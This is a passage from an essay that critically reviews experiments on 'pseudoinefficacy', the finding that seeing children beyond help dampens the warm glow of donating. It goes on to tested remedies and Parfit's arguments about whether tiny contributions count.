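The first experiment closely followed the one with Rokia's letter. After filling in a survey, 94 undergraduates at Göteborg University each received seven ten-kronor coins, an envelope and a request to give some of the money to Save the Children. Forty-three read about one child, either Rokia or a nine-year-old boy called Moussa. The other 51 read about both and learned that their donation would go to one or the other.

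Students who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average, and students who read about two gave 20.2, about a quarter less. Those who read about two also felt less positive about donating (3.1 compared with 3.7, on a scale from −1 to 5).

Västfjäll and colleagues doubt that these students saw their gift as a drop in the bucket, since it would reach one of only two children. But the students' rating of how likely their donation was to make a real difference also fell, from 2.4 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. This fall just missed statistical significance, though relative to the spread of answers it was not much smaller than the fall in positive feeling. The students may have given less because giving felt less good, because they expected it to achieve less, or both. None of the later experiments measured what people thought a donation would achieve.

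It is also unclear whether the students gave real money. They had an envelope for their coins, but they also circled an amount on a form, and Västfjäll and colleagues later describe the donations as hypothetical.

Another problem is that students who read about two children did not know which one they would help, and uncertainty can be unpleasant in itself. The second experiment separated this uncertainty from the knowledge that some children would get nothing. In it, 104 Göteborg students imagined donating to a girl called Nayani, who would probably die without help. Some saw her photograph alone. Others saw it in colour beside faded black-and-white photographs of six more children, and read that Nayani was the one they could help. A third group saw all seven children in colour and read that they could help one, without learning which.

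On a scale from 0 to 7, expected warm glow averaged 3.3 for Nayani alone and 2.5 when the students knew they could help her but not the other six. Compassion for her also fell, from 4.1 to 3.2. Uncertainty can't explain these drops, because these students knew whom they would help. Students who did not know averaged 2.9 for warm glow, which did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

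The faded photographs are a weakness. Västfjäll and colleagues accept that fading may have changed how people reacted to the six children. A row of grey faces beside one in colour might also suggest that the six are already beyond help.

### Five pictures and 543 Americans

The third experiment was much larger and showed every child in the same way. In it, 543 American adults first read a description of warm glow and recalled a time they had felt it. Each then saw one of five pictures. The most crowded picture showed a starving child called Ofelo on the left and six children ill from dirty water on the right. Participants imagined giving money to a trusted organisation that could help Ofelo but not the others, and rated from 0 to 100 how much warm glow they would expect to feel.

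Everyone then rated the other four pictures in mixed orders. The experiment produced two sets of averages, one from different people who had each seen only one picture, and one from the same people rating all five.

| Children within reach | Children out of reach | First picture only (different people) | All five pictures (same 502 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
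| 1 | 6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 | 51.4 |

When people could help one child, their warm glow fell as the number of children out of reach rose. Västfjäll and colleagues report that the first ratings differed significantly across the five groups, and mark the three averages for one child as significantly different from one another. Their figures barely support the first claim and do not support the second.

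The overall test gives a number called F, which is large when groups differ by more than the spread of individual answers would lead us to expect. Västfjäll and colleagues report F = 2.39 with 1 and 540 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom should reflect how many groups and people were compared, and these cannot be right for the five groups and 513 people in the table of results. The averages, standard deviations and group sizes in that table give the same F with 4 and 508 degrees of freedom. The p value is then almost exactly .05, which means that if the pictures made no difference, about one experiment in twenty would still give differences this large. With the printed degrees of freedom, p would be about .12, which is not significant.

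Much of that F comes from the 80 people who could help two children but not a third. They expected more warm glow than any other group, with a rating of 60.4. The theory predicts that the third child would lower their rating below the 55.8 for two children alone. Without this group, F drops to 1.67 and p rises to about .17.

Comparing the groups two at a time gives a similar result. The usual statistic is t, the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which must reach about 2 to count as significant. Average warm glow was 4.1 points lower when one child was out of reach (t of about 1) and 7.8 points lower when six were (t of about 1.9, p of about .065). Differences of this size are hard to detect because people's answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 32 points. A reliable test would have needed roughly 270 people in each group for the 7.8-point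 difference and nearly a thousand for the 4.1-point difference.

The ratings from people who saw all five pictures are much stronger evidence. Some people put every answer near 90 and others near 20, and comparing each person's ratings only with their own removes that variation. Average warm glow was 53.6 for helping one child alone, 49.6 with one other out of reach and 45.4 with six. The differences between the five pictures were far too consistent to be chance (F = 35.57). As predicted, a third child out of reach now lowered the warm glow of helping two, though only from 53.7 to 51.4.

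The falls for a single child within reach are nearly the same size in both sets of ratings. The groups who saw one picture were therefore probably too small to show the effect clearly, and it may well exist in people who have nothing to compare. But it is modest, since a fall of 8.2 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about three quarters in the experiment with Nayani.

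### Questions in a fixed order

People who rate the warm glow of helping Ofelo when six other children are also pictured, and then when Ofelo appears alone, could notice that the help is the same and repeat their first answer. The Americans who saw all five pictures mostly didn't do this, so Västfjäll and colleagues tested it again in two experiments at the University of Oregon. In one, 143 students answered in a classroom by pressing buttons, and in the other, 48 students answered on computers in a laboratory.

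All participants answered the same four questions in the same order. In the first, they could help six children but not a seventh, called Okeke. Then they could help two but not a third, and then one but not a second. The last question was about one child alone.

In both experiments, warm glow declined over the first three questions, then rose to its highest level when the question was about one child alone. The students expected to feel better about helping one child, with nobody left out, than about helping six children while a seventh went without. The rise between the last two questions was statistically significant in the laboratory. The classroom system did not record who gave which answer, so the researchers could not test the rise there.

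Västfjäll and colleagues regard the order of the questions as a strength. They argue that by the end, students should have recognised that they could help only one child in each of the last two scenarios and had no need to change their rating. The students changed it anyway, which suggests that the effect is robust.

Every student also answered the questions in the same order, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the children in each question from the effect of the order. A question in which nobody goes without may come as a relief after three in which somebody does, and students might rate it higher than they would have on its own. They could also guess that the researchers, having removed the second child, expected a different answer. The large American experiment varied the order and found a smaller gap, with 53.6 for one child alone and 51.4 for two children with a third out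 of reach.

Västfjäll and colleagues discuss a different concern, that students in a classroom want to look generous in front of others. They reply that the laboratory students, who answered individually, gave similar ratings. This is a fair reply about reputation, but it does not address guessing, since both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

Alternatively, people may not have corrected themselves because they saw nothing to correct. Västfjäll and colleagues hold that children out of reach should be irrelevant to a person's feelings about the child within reach. Those children are irrelevant to what the donation would do for the child who can be helped. But people were rating how good they expected to feel, and it is not obviously a mistake to expect less pleasure from a good deed when six other children are dying in the same picture. A doctor who saves one patient from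 a bus crash and loses six has done as much for that patient as if there had been no others, yet nobody would think the doctor confused for going home unhappy. The doctor would be making a mistake if that unhappiness made them less willing to treat the next survivor.

### How a bad feeling could weaken a good one

Västfjäll and colleagues propose that people blend two feelings, a good one from the thought of helping one child and a bad one from seeing the children they can't help. In their account, when people are asked how good it would feel to help the one child, they report this blend because they can't easily tell which part of it came from which child.

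The theory's predictions depend heavily on how the feelings combine. In Hsee's dinnerware experiment, the broken pieces in the larger set could lower the average value of a piece but not the total value of the set.

Västfjäll and colleagues cite two purer examples. In a study of furniture by Manjit Yadav, people liked an excellent bed more than another group liked the same bed with a fairly good chest. In another study, rhesus monkeys preferred a favourite food alone to the same food with a less attractive one added. The extra item was good, so a buyer or a monkey who added up the values should have preferred the pair. Averaging would explain the opposite preference, because adding a good item lowers the average if it is worse than what is already there.

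Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that feelings about children combine "perhaps through some form of affective averaging", without testing a formula. The ratings from the 502 people who saw all five pictures allow a rough check. Suppose that each child in a picture counts equally and that a child within reach is worth 53.6 points. One child out of reach brings the average down to 49.6, so that child must be worth 45.6. With one child within reach and six out of reach, the average should then be

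(53.6 + 6 × 45.6) / 7 = 46.7,

and the actual figure was 45.4. With two within reach and one out of reach it should be 50.9, and the actual figure was 51.4. If each child out of reach had instead taken away the same 4 points, six of them would have taken away 24 and left a warm glow of about 30.

Averaging also gives the right order of warm glow for the Oregon students. Warm glow should be highest for helping one child alone, followed by helping six with one left out, two with one left out, and one with one left out. Both experiments found this order.

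This gives the theory some support, but other explanations could also fit. People may pay less attention to each additional child, so that the first one out of reach matters a good deal and the next five add little. The formula also fails for the 80 people whose first picture showed two children within reach and one out of reach, predicting about 52 when they gave 60.4.

If the formula is roughly right, the children out of reach dilute the warm glow rather than cancel it. At 45.6 points, they count for only a little less than a child within reach, so their effect is like that of the fairly good chest on the excellent bed.

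### Plain shapes and pictures of sharks

The last two experiments tested whether the bad feeling weakens warm glow. The glow might instead weaken because a crowded picture gives people more to look at, or because they can help only a small share of the children. Göteborg students took part online and rated their expected warm glow from 0 to 100.

In the first of these experiments, 44 students saw one child alone, 54 saw the child with six others who could not be helped, and 44 saw the child with six plain shapes. Compared with seeing the child alone, seeing the six other children significantly lowered warm glow (t = 2.31), but seeing the shapes did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, students felt slightly bad looking at the six children (−0.28) and slightly good looking at the shapes (0.31).

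In the other experiment, unpleasant photographs replaced the shapes. The photographs, including one of a shark, came from a standard collection that psychologists use to provoke emotions. The child appeared alone for 35 students, with six other children out of reach for 26, and with six unpleasant photographs for 43. Both the other six children (t = 2.07) and the photographs (t = 2.27) lowered warm glow. Students felt about equally bad looking at the six children (average −0.54) and the photographs (−0.53).

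The unpleasant photographs, such as those of sharks, are the most informative part of the series because they don't show anyone who needs help. They can't make a donation look small or lead donors to consider what share of those in need they helped. If the photographs still lower warm glow, a bad feeling is enough to lower it, without any thoughts about proportions or futility.

Differences between individual students are consistent with this. Those who felt worse about the children out of reach expected less warm glow from helping the child within reach, with correlations of 0.32 in one experiment and 0.48 in the other. The correlation was 0.35 for the unpleasant photographs and zero for the shapes.

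If this explanation is correct, "pseudoinefficacy" is a slightly misleading name for what the experiments measured. A student whose warm glow fades at the sight of a shark may still judge correctly what the donation would achieve. Any bad news in a charity's letter might also reduce the warm glow.

### Small groups and a misprint

The evidence from the shapes and photographs is weaker than the argument requires. The correlation of 0.48 comes from only 26 students, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The overall tests in the two experiments have F values of 2.99 and 3.01, both with p just above .05.

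Because the groups were small, it is also surprising that both experiments found a fall in warm glow. If six children out of reach lower warm glow by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as they did in the large American sample, the experiment with shapes had roughly a one in five chance of detecting the fall and the experiment with photographs about one in seven. Swedish students may react more strongly than American adults, but we can't rule out from the published figures that Västfjäll and colleagues were lucky or had some freedom in choosing which results and analyses to publish.

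The crucial result for the shapes also contains an error. Västfjäll and colleagues report t = 0.91 and p = .92 for the comparison between the child alone and the child with shapes, but a t of 0.91 would give a p of about .37, and a p of .92 would correspond to a t of about 0.1. The same mismatch appears in their 2014 manuscript, which also included two donation studies that they left out of the published paper.

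The error would not matter much if they had compared the shapes directly with the six children, but they report no such test of warm glow. They compared each with the child alone, found a significant difference only for the six children, and concluded that the children have an effect that the shapes lack. That doesn't follow, because if the shapes lowered warm glow by as much as a t of 0.91 implies, a direct comparison between shapes and children would give a t of only about 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

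Even a correct result for the shapes would not completely rule out distraction. A photograph of a shark catches the eye more than a plain shape does, so students may have paid less attention to the child when the other pictures were upsetting. Equally gripping but pleasant pictures, such as a litter of puppies, would be a better comparison.

### What happened in later tests

No independent team appears to have published a replication of these experiments by late 2026, but other researchers have built on them. In *Why Donate and for What?*, Tommasi, Morandini and colleagues describe pseudoinefficacy as a cognitive bias. They hypothesize that it makes people less likely to donate, reduces the amounts they give, and affects experienced donors and volunteers differently from others. They collected no data and leave these hypotheses for future research to test.

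The closest thing to a replication is *An Introspection Intervention for Perceived Inefficacy in Charitable Giving* (2019), a doctoral dissertation by Mayorga, one of the original researchers. Mayorga tried to reproduce the effect and then find a way to reduce it, but the effect did not appear in either of the two experiments. The test was not independent, and Slovic chaired the dissertation committee, but neither researcher had an obvious reason to want the replication to fail.

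In the first experiment, 605 Americans watched a 20-second Save the Children video about famine in Yemen, centred on an emaciated baby called Nusair. About half also saw a picture of other children and read that countless more were at risk, and that some had been forced to flee violence and often could not receive aid. Some participants in each half then did a short exercise that asked them to think about their decision.

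Expected warm glow averaged 61.7 among people who had seen the children out of reach and 58.5 among people who had not. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Among participants who did no thinking exercise, the averages were nearly identical, at 60.1 and 60.3. Across all participants, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7.5. The experiment was therefore large enough to show that the extra picture and text did not cause a fall of 4 to 8 points, like those in the earlier American study.

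Participants also said how much of a $100 prize they would give to Save the Children if they won, and the winner had to give that amount. Those who saw the children out of reach offered $49.58 on average and those who did not offered $45.26, again not a significant difference. People who saw those children were more satisfied with their decision, which was the only significant result and the opposite of what Mayorga had predicted.

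Mayorga points out that the video may have overwhelmed the picture. Participants found the video more unpleasant, so if people average their feelings, adding the milder picture could have made the whole appeal feel slightly better. This would reconcile the result with the averaging theory, but it would also mean that children out of reach lower warm glow in some appeals and raise it in others, depending on how upsetting the rest of the appeal is. A charity could not predict the result without first measuring how people felt about each part.

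The second experiment, on blood donation, involved 384 people who had rarely or never given blood. They read about a girl who depends on regular transfusions and saw a picture of her looking happy. About half also saw a photograph of someone giving blood and read facts about the need for blood, including that 4.5 million Americans require a transfusion each year. Expected warm glow was 65.1 with this material and 67.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

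A distressing video can't explain this second failure, since the experiment used no video and the girl's picture was cheerful. But the experiment only loosely resembled the original ones. Nobody in it was out of reach, and the added photograph showed a medical procedure, not a person going without help.

The Yemen experiment was closer, but it also differed in ways that might matter. The original participants saw a few named children and read that they could not help particular ones. In the Yemen appeal, the children out of reach had no names, and there were countless others like them. Mayorga suggests that the effect may need identified individuals or a feeling of utter hopelessness, or may occur only in certain groups, such as young students. Youth probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 543 Americans in the earlier experiment were 38 on average.

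A much better test would repeat that earlier experiment with at least 270 people in each group and analyse only their ratings of the first picture they saw, which would remove the hints that come from seeing several versions. It would also ask the same people how much good they thought the donation would do, to show whether children out of reach change that belief or only the feeling.

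## Whether people give less: the donation studies and the tested remedies

Pseudoinefficacy would matter most if it led people to help less, but only one of the seven experiments that Västfjäll and colleagues published in 2015 measured donations. In that experiment, students gave less when they did not know which of two children, Rokia or Moussa, they would help. Yet the discoverers of pseudoinefficacy sometimes write as if they had shown that it reduces helping. In a chapter of *Psychological Perspectives on Financial Decision Making*, edited by Zaleskiewicz and Traczyk (2020), Västfjäll and Slovic say that warm glow fell when people thought about someone beyond help, and add that "donations decreased as well".

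The two donation studies that appear only in the April 2014 manuscript had more complicated results than a simple fall in giving.

### Two opposite reactions

In the first study, 662 University of Oregon undergraduates saw one child they could help and six others "for whom aid may not be available". They imagined having $25 in their wallets and said how much they would give to the one child. In pilot tests, some people had reacted to the six children by offering large gifts and expecting a lot of warm glow. Västfjäll and colleagues therefore asked the students whether they agreed that thinking about the children they couldn't help had made them less motivated to help the one they could. They also asked whether the students agreed that seeing those six children had made them feel bad and had motivated them to help in order to feel better.

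The researchers called students demotivated if they agreed with only the first statement and motivated if they agreed with only the second. The remaining students disagreed with both. These three groups account for all 662 students, leaving none who agreed with both statements, which is odd because a person could easily feel both discouraged and guilty.

The second study involved 353 American adults, who also saw one child they could help and six others. They all saw the same pictures, but some read that the six could not be helped, and the rest read that other donors had already helped them. Participants said how much they would give to the one child, up to $50. They did not spend their own money, but the researchers promised to draw some of the answers at random and donate those amounts.

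| Reaction to the six children | Students | Average gift, out of $25 | American adults (both versions) | Average gift with six beyond help, out of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotivated | 203 | $9.45 | 51 | $13.30 |
| Neither | 269 | $10.81 | 222 | $17.50 |
| Motivated | 190 | $14.24 | 80 | $25.70 |

When the adults read that other donors had helped the six children, all three groups gave similar amounts, averaging between $22.10 and $23.80.

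### What the two studies can show

Every student in the first study saw the six children, so we can't tell what they would have given after seeing only one. The researchers also grouped the students by how they said the appeal had affected them. A student who rarely gives to charity might readily agree that the appeal was demotivating, and a generous student might explain a large gift as a response to feeling bad. The groups could therefore have differed as they did even if seeing six children had no effect on what anyone gave.

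Judging by the averages, standard deviations and group sizes, the motivated students gave reliably more than the students who reported neither reaction (t of about 4). The demotivated students expected clearly less warm glow than those who reported neither, with an average of 60 out of 100 compared with 66, but they gave only $1.36 less, a difference that could be chance (t of about 1.6).

In the second study, no group saw the child alone. The demotivated group may have given less because children beyond help discourage giving, or because news of other donors encouraged the comparison group to give more. Hearing that six similar children have already received help is evidence that donations work, and people often give more when they know that others have given.

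The sorting causes another problem because people answered the two statements after reading one of the two versions, which could have affected their answers. Someone might feel demotivated after reading that six children are beyond help but not after reading that they are safe. The demotivated people in the two halves of the study may therefore have been different kinds of people, and comparing their gifts would then not show how the same people react to different news.

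Västfjäll and colleagues report a significant interaction (p = .04), meaning that the difference in giving between the two versions depended on the group. Overall, giving did not differ significantly between the versions. If each group made up the same share of both halves, people gave about $19 on average when the six were beyond help and $22 or $23 when others had helped them. People might really give less when the six are beyond help, but the study doesn't establish that.

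The ratings of the pictures also fit the theory poorly. On a scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), people who read that the six children were beyond help gave the picture an average of 0.34, meaning it made them feel slightly good. The same picture averaged 1.61 when the children had received help. Since the average participant did not feel bad, bad feelings can hardly have dampened that person's warm glow. Bad feelings may still have dampened the warm glow of the 51 demotivated people, whose ratings the researchers do not report separately.

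### Could the two reactions cancel out?

If learning about children they can't help discourages some donors but leads others to give more, the average gift might not change. This could explain why Mayorga found no fall in donations in the experiment about famine in Yemen, which included a comparison group who saw nothing about those children.

If seeing children they cannot help leads some people to give less and others to give more, gifts should be more spread out. In the Yemen experiment they were, but only slightly. The standard deviation was about $35 among people who saw those children and $33.50 among people who did not. Suppose the extra children made three in ten people give $10 less and another three in ten give $10 more, regardless of how generous they were to begin with. The average would stay the same and the standard deviation would rise by only about $1. An experiment with 605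 people could not distinguish that rise from chance, so opposite reactions remain possible, though there is little evidence for them.

A better way to test it is to identify the people likely to feel demotivated before they see an appeal. Mayorga's 2013 master's thesis suggested how. In a sample of students, those who said that a child beyond help demotivated them scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and to feel negative emotions strongly. They also had more trouble managing such emotions, which statistically accounted for the link between neuroticism and demotivation. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that motivated people may feel just as bad but repair their mood by helping. They cite a 1984 experiment in which sad people helped more only if they believed that helping would make them feel better.

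This could plausibly explain why the same picture might make one person give more and another turn away. But when Mayorga measured the same difficulty with emotions in the Yemen experiment, people who struggled to manage their emotions did not lose more warm glow or give less because of the children they could not help.

### Three remedies for a fading glow

Västfjäll's *Pseudoinefficacy in voluntary resource allocation* describes a later project that included more than 30 experiments and field studies, with data from Sweden and the United States. One of its main results was that three kinds of intervention could reduce pseudoinefficacy. The 2020 chapter explains how Västfjäll and Slovic tested them.

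Participants read about Rokia, rated how they felt about donating to her and said how much they would give. They then learned about Moussa, whom they could not help because the charity did not work in his country, and answered the questions about Rokia again. In the control group, positive feeling fell from about 7 to 3 on a 10-point scale, and donations fell by 15%.

The other participants received one of three remedies. The first reminded them that their bad feelings came from being unable to help Moussa. This approach drew on a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, in which the weather affected how satisfied people said they were with their lives until the researchers drew attention to it. The second remedy was the story of the two drowning children. The third was a short lesson explaining that many donors feel better about a programme that helps 100 people than about one that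 also helps 100 but leaves 5,000 others without help.

With each remedy, positive feeling fell from 7 to 5 instead of to 3. Västfjäll and Slovic also report that donations fell significantly less than in the control group, but they do not say by how much. They also leave out the number of participants and any test statistics, so it is hard to judge how reliable the results are.

The design improves on the earlier donation studies because each person says what they would give to Rokia before hearing about Moussa. The results also suggest that warm glow predicts donations poorly. Positive feeling in the control group fell by more than half, but gifts fell by less than a sixth. If the remedies restored half of the lost donations, as they did with the lost feeling, they would add only 7 or 8% of the original gift.

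But asking the same question twice, with one piece of news in between, strongly suggests to participants that the news should matter. Västfjäll and Slovic do not mention a group that answered twice without hearing about Moussa, or after hearing something irrelevant, so some of the fall may have come from the repetition. The remedies could also work by suggestion, because someone who has just agreed that a second drowning child is no reason to abandon the first can tell which answer the researchers consider right.

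The lesson that Small and colleagues gave makes this worry more serious. It implied that people give too much to a single child, and it cut gifts to Rokia by about half. Västfjäll and Slovic's lesson implied that people give too little, and their participants gave more. Perhaps both groups corrected an error, but they may simply have followed the hint.

### Asking donors to think harder

Prompting people to reason about a gift is a risky remedy because it can make them less generous. In *Thinking, good and bad?*, Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) compared two such prompts. They told 245 Israeli students about either one child or eight children with cancer, and asked how much they would donate from a 100-shekel prize they might win. Some students first read an instruction to rely only on rational considerations. Others first rated how much four things should influence their decision: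 their empathy, the number of children, the scope of the problem and how closely they identified with the case.

Without any prompt, students gave an average of 65 shekels to one child and 39 to eight children. Students told to be rational gave the single child 50 shekels, and those who rated the four considerations gave 44. The two prompted groups together gave the eight children an average of 52 shekels, but this increase could be due to chance. Moche and colleagues, who also ran the experiment with 655 people in Sweden, conclude that deliberation removed the preference for a single child mainly by making people less generous to that child.

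Rating considerations in this way is a form of what Västfjäll and others now call structured introspection. The final report of a later project, also called *Thinking, good and bad?*, describes it as a "validated method" that helps people act on their own values, and cites the Israeli and Swedish experiments as support. Students who reflected treated one child and eight children much more alike, so the experiments support the claim that reflection makes people more consistent, but they give charities little reason to expect more money.

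Mayorga directly tested whether structured introspection reduces pseudoinefficacy, with mixed results. In the Yemen experiment, some participants rated how much the war and famine and the baby's need should influence their decision. If they had also seen the children out of reach, they rated how much those children should influence it too.

| What participants saw | Average gift without an exercise | Average gift after structured introspection |
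|---|---|---|
| The baby alone | $45.41 | $41.15 |
| The baby and children out of reach | $46.76 | $52.10 |

Overall, people who did the exercise gave no more than people who did not. Among those who did it, people who had seen only the baby gave less than people who had also seen the children out of reach. Those who had seen only the baby were also more likely to express scepticism about the charity in their comments, and some felt "slightly manipulated".

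Introspection looked more promising in the experiment on blood donation, where it raised people's self-efficacy from 3.4 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. But about a week later, 7 of the 102 people who had done the introspection exercise had given blood, tried to, or made an appointment, compared with 10 of the 110 who were given no exercise. These numbers are too small to show that introspection did harm, but there is no sign that it led more people to donate.

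In *Structured reflection increases intentions to reduce other people's health risks during COVID-19*, Ramos, Grant and colleagues (2022) report a benefit in a different setting. But that result is also about intentions, which can be far from actions, as the blood donors show.

### Making the effect of a gift concrete

Fundraisers can also try to strengthen donors' belief that their gifts will help. In 2013 Cynthia Cryder, George Loewenstein and Richard Scheines reported three experiments in which people gave more to a charity after reading concrete details of what it did. For example, a letter might say that a gift will pay for bottles of clean water, rather than just that the charity provides relief. The details seemed to increase giving partly by making donors feel their money would have more impact.

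This approach suits donors who underestimate what their gift will do. An official who sees 4,500 survivors as 1.8% of a camp might think differently after reading what happens to one of them. The approach seems less likely to relieve sadness about the people left out, since a donor can know exactly what a bottle of water does and still feel miserable about those who won't get one. The effect also may not be large, since donations changed little in the experiments on effectiveness that Hornsey and colleagues combined.

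In 2013, Christopher Hsee and others proposed a method called unit asking, in which charities first ask donors how much they would give to help one person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. According to Västfjäll and Slovic, people who answered in this order valued helping the group more highly because they tried to be consistent with their first answer. Their answers still did not rise in proportion to the number of people. Unit asking addresses the size of the group, but it was not designed for cases where some people in the group cannot be helped.

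### Leaving out the scale of the need

The simplest remedy is to avoid mentioning the people whom the donor can't help. In the 2014 manuscript, Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that charities could "delete or minimize reference to the larger need". They think one charity probably discouraged many donors by printing "3 million in need" above a picture of a starving child. They compare this with a pattern of runway lights that led pilots to land short of the runway until someone changed the pattern.

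One objection is that leaving out the figure misleads donors. The runway lights gave pilots a false idea of where the ground was, but three million people really were in need. A donor who never reads that figure may think the crisis is small or nearly over. The number in need may not affect what $20 does for one child, but it matters for other decisions, such as whether to give again next year or press a government to act.

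No letter can include everything, and a charity that accurately describes what a gift will do has not deceived anyone about the gift. Leaving out a widely known figure seems fairly harmless. Keeping the figure out of everything the charity publishes is harder to defend, as is a letter implying that the child in the picture is the only one still waiting for help.

Charities also probably would not gain much by leaving out the other children, since mentioning them did not reduce gifts in the Yemen experiment. If some donors give more because they feel bad about the children they can't help, a charity that doesn't mention those children would lose the extra money.

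Some other remedies keep the figure but are meant to change how donors respond to it. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest using a story by the American writer Loren Eiseley, in which a man on a beach is throwing stranded starfish back into the sea. The narrator objects that one man could never make a difference when there are thousands of starfish on miles of sand. The man throws another and replies, "It makes a difference for this one." The story shows the full scale of the problem and still gives a good reason to act, but the researchers do not report testing whether it increases donations.

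Real donations during the Syrian war show that people can give generously while knowing that most victims are out of their reach. In September 2015, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a young Syrian boy, lying dead on a Turkish beach. Västfjäll and Slovic report that gifts to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose from about 30,000 kronor a day in the week before the photograph appeared to about two million a day in the week after. Within six weeks, donations were back to their earlier level. The war had already killed hundreds of thousands of people when the photograph appeared, and it was widely known that a donation could not end it. We can't tell from these donations whether people would have given even more if they had known less about the war.

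## Parfit's pints of water: whether a tiny contribution counts

The man throwing starfish back into the sea had a good answer for the narrator because each throw saved a particular starfish. Many contributions are harder to defend. Someone who pours a pint of water into a cart that serves a thousand people cannot point to anyone whose thirst it relieved. In a national election, the same candidate would almost always have won without any one person's vote. Philosophers disagree about whether such contributions achieve anything and, if they don't, why people should make them.

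### When one person gets all the help

In *The Life You Can Save* (2022), Peter Singer discusses the complaint that donations to the poor are "drops in the ocean", and quotes high school students who said there would never be enough money to help everyone. He answers with a version of the refugee camp experiments, in which aid would save 1,500 people. He argues that the rescue is "anything but futile" for those people, their families and their friends, however many others are in the camp.

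This answer works because the help fully meets somebody's need. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, doubts that many individual acts have any effect, but still accepts that one act of charity may save someone's life.

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, tries to explain why people who know this still feel that helping is pointless. They start by recognizing that there is strong reason to help people in great need. But they also know that many of those people will suffer whatever they do, and they come to think of each one mainly as a member of a hopelessly large group. Even successful help then seems like removing a drop from a sea of suffering, and they wrongly conclude that they have no strong reason to help anyone in the group.

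Unger compares a driver who leaves a wounded man to lose his leg with a person who ignores a request from UNICEF for $100. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the other person. One possible defense is that the driver could have solved a whole problem, while children would have kept dying even if the other person had given the $100. Unger replies that the wounded man is also part of a continuing problem, since many people in the world have infected legs and many of them will lose those legs. Helping him seems to solve a whole problem only because we don't count him among them.

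In another of Unger's stories, lunatics have hidden bombs in ten of the world's busiest airports. You can find and disarm one bomb, but only by stealing a billionaire's gold key. Unger reports that people approve of the theft, although the other nine bombs still go off and nobody knows in advance who will be saved. He thinks the drama of the bombs stops people from seeing the victims as a hopeless mass. His impression of how people respond is weaker evidence than an experiment, and disarming one bomb in ten removes a much larger share of the problem than saving one child among millions. But his explanation fits Bartels and Burnett's later finding that people cared more about the share saved when they pictured those at risk as a single group.

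### A pint for a thousand thirsty men

Singer's answer does not apply when no one person's help is noticeable to any recipient. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a thousand wounded men lying in a desert with intense thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, which someone will drive to the men, who will share the water equally. Each pint gives every man a thousandth of a pint, or about half a millilitre.

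Suppose a hundred people have already poured in their pints, so each man will get at least a tenth of a pint. Parfit assumes that a man who drinks this much could not notice another thousandth of a pint. If effects that nobody notices don't matter, none of the other 900 people has a reason to pour, and the men will stay very thirsty. If all 900 pour, each man gets a full pint. Parfit thinks each of them clearly should pour, so it must be a mistake to ignore effects that are too small to notice.

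Parfit rejects the view that each pint in effect gives one man a full drink, because no man would have gone without water if one donor had stayed at home. He also shows that dividing the total benefit among the helpers can lead to terrible decisions. In one example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth person joins them, each person's equal share is 20 lives. But the miners would have survived without the fifth person, who could have saved ten other people elsewhere. In another version, only four people are available, and one of them could leave to save fifty other people. Fifty is more than a one-quarter share of 25 miners, but if that person leaves, all hundred miners die.

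Someone who sees their help as a drop in the bucket divides the good it does by the size of the problem, while someone who makes the mistake about the miners divides the good by the number of helpers. Neither calculation shows what would happen if one person acted differently.

Counting shares is the first of five mistakes in what Parfit calls moral mathematics. The others are looking only at the effects of single acts, ignoring very small chances, ignoring very small effects, and ignoring effects that nobody can perceive. Parfit illustrates the mistake about single acts with two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did anything wrong. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Similarly,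 a person can have a reason to pour in a pint because the donors together relieve the men's thirst.

Parfit accepts that some contributions are not worthwhile. If the cart holds only a thousand pints and is already full, a latecomer's pint will just make it overflow. The latecomer has no reason to pour, even though the men could drink more. This is actual inefficacy, and it arises because the cart has no room left, not because one pint is small.

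### The chance of tipping an outcome

Some contributions have no effect at all unless the total reaches a threshold. Suppose that a charity will dig a well for 1,000 villagers if it receives 1,000 equal gifts, and that the gifts will achieve nothing if it receives fewer. A donor's gift makes a difference only if exactly 999 other people give. If the donor thinks that every number of other gifts from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000. The expected value of the gift is the benefit multiplied by that chance:

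1/1,000 × 1,000 villagers = 1 villager.

The same holds for any number N, because a 1 in N chance of producing a benefit of N units has an expected value of 1 unit. The gift will probably achieve nothing, but on average it does as much good as a gift that is certain to provide water for one person.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses this reasoning to explain why it can be wrong to buy a chicken from a factory farm. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If 67 people each buy a chicken one day, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one of them had bought nothing. One person's purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which is as bad on average as causing one to suffer for certain.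 Singer had argued similarly in 1980 that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens is as good as saving ten for certain.

Parfit applies the idea to voting. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. The country then had about 200 million people. If the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit worth $50, the total benefit would be $10 billion, and the expected benefit of one vote would be $100.

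Parfit disagrees with people who think it is irrational to consider such tiny chances when millions are at risk, though he allows that they may be right when few are. If the designers of nuclear reactors ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance that a component would fail, and there were many reactors with many such components, a catastrophe would soon follow.

### When the outcome is not close

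The calculation for the well depended on what the donor believed about everyone else. Other beliefs give very different answers.

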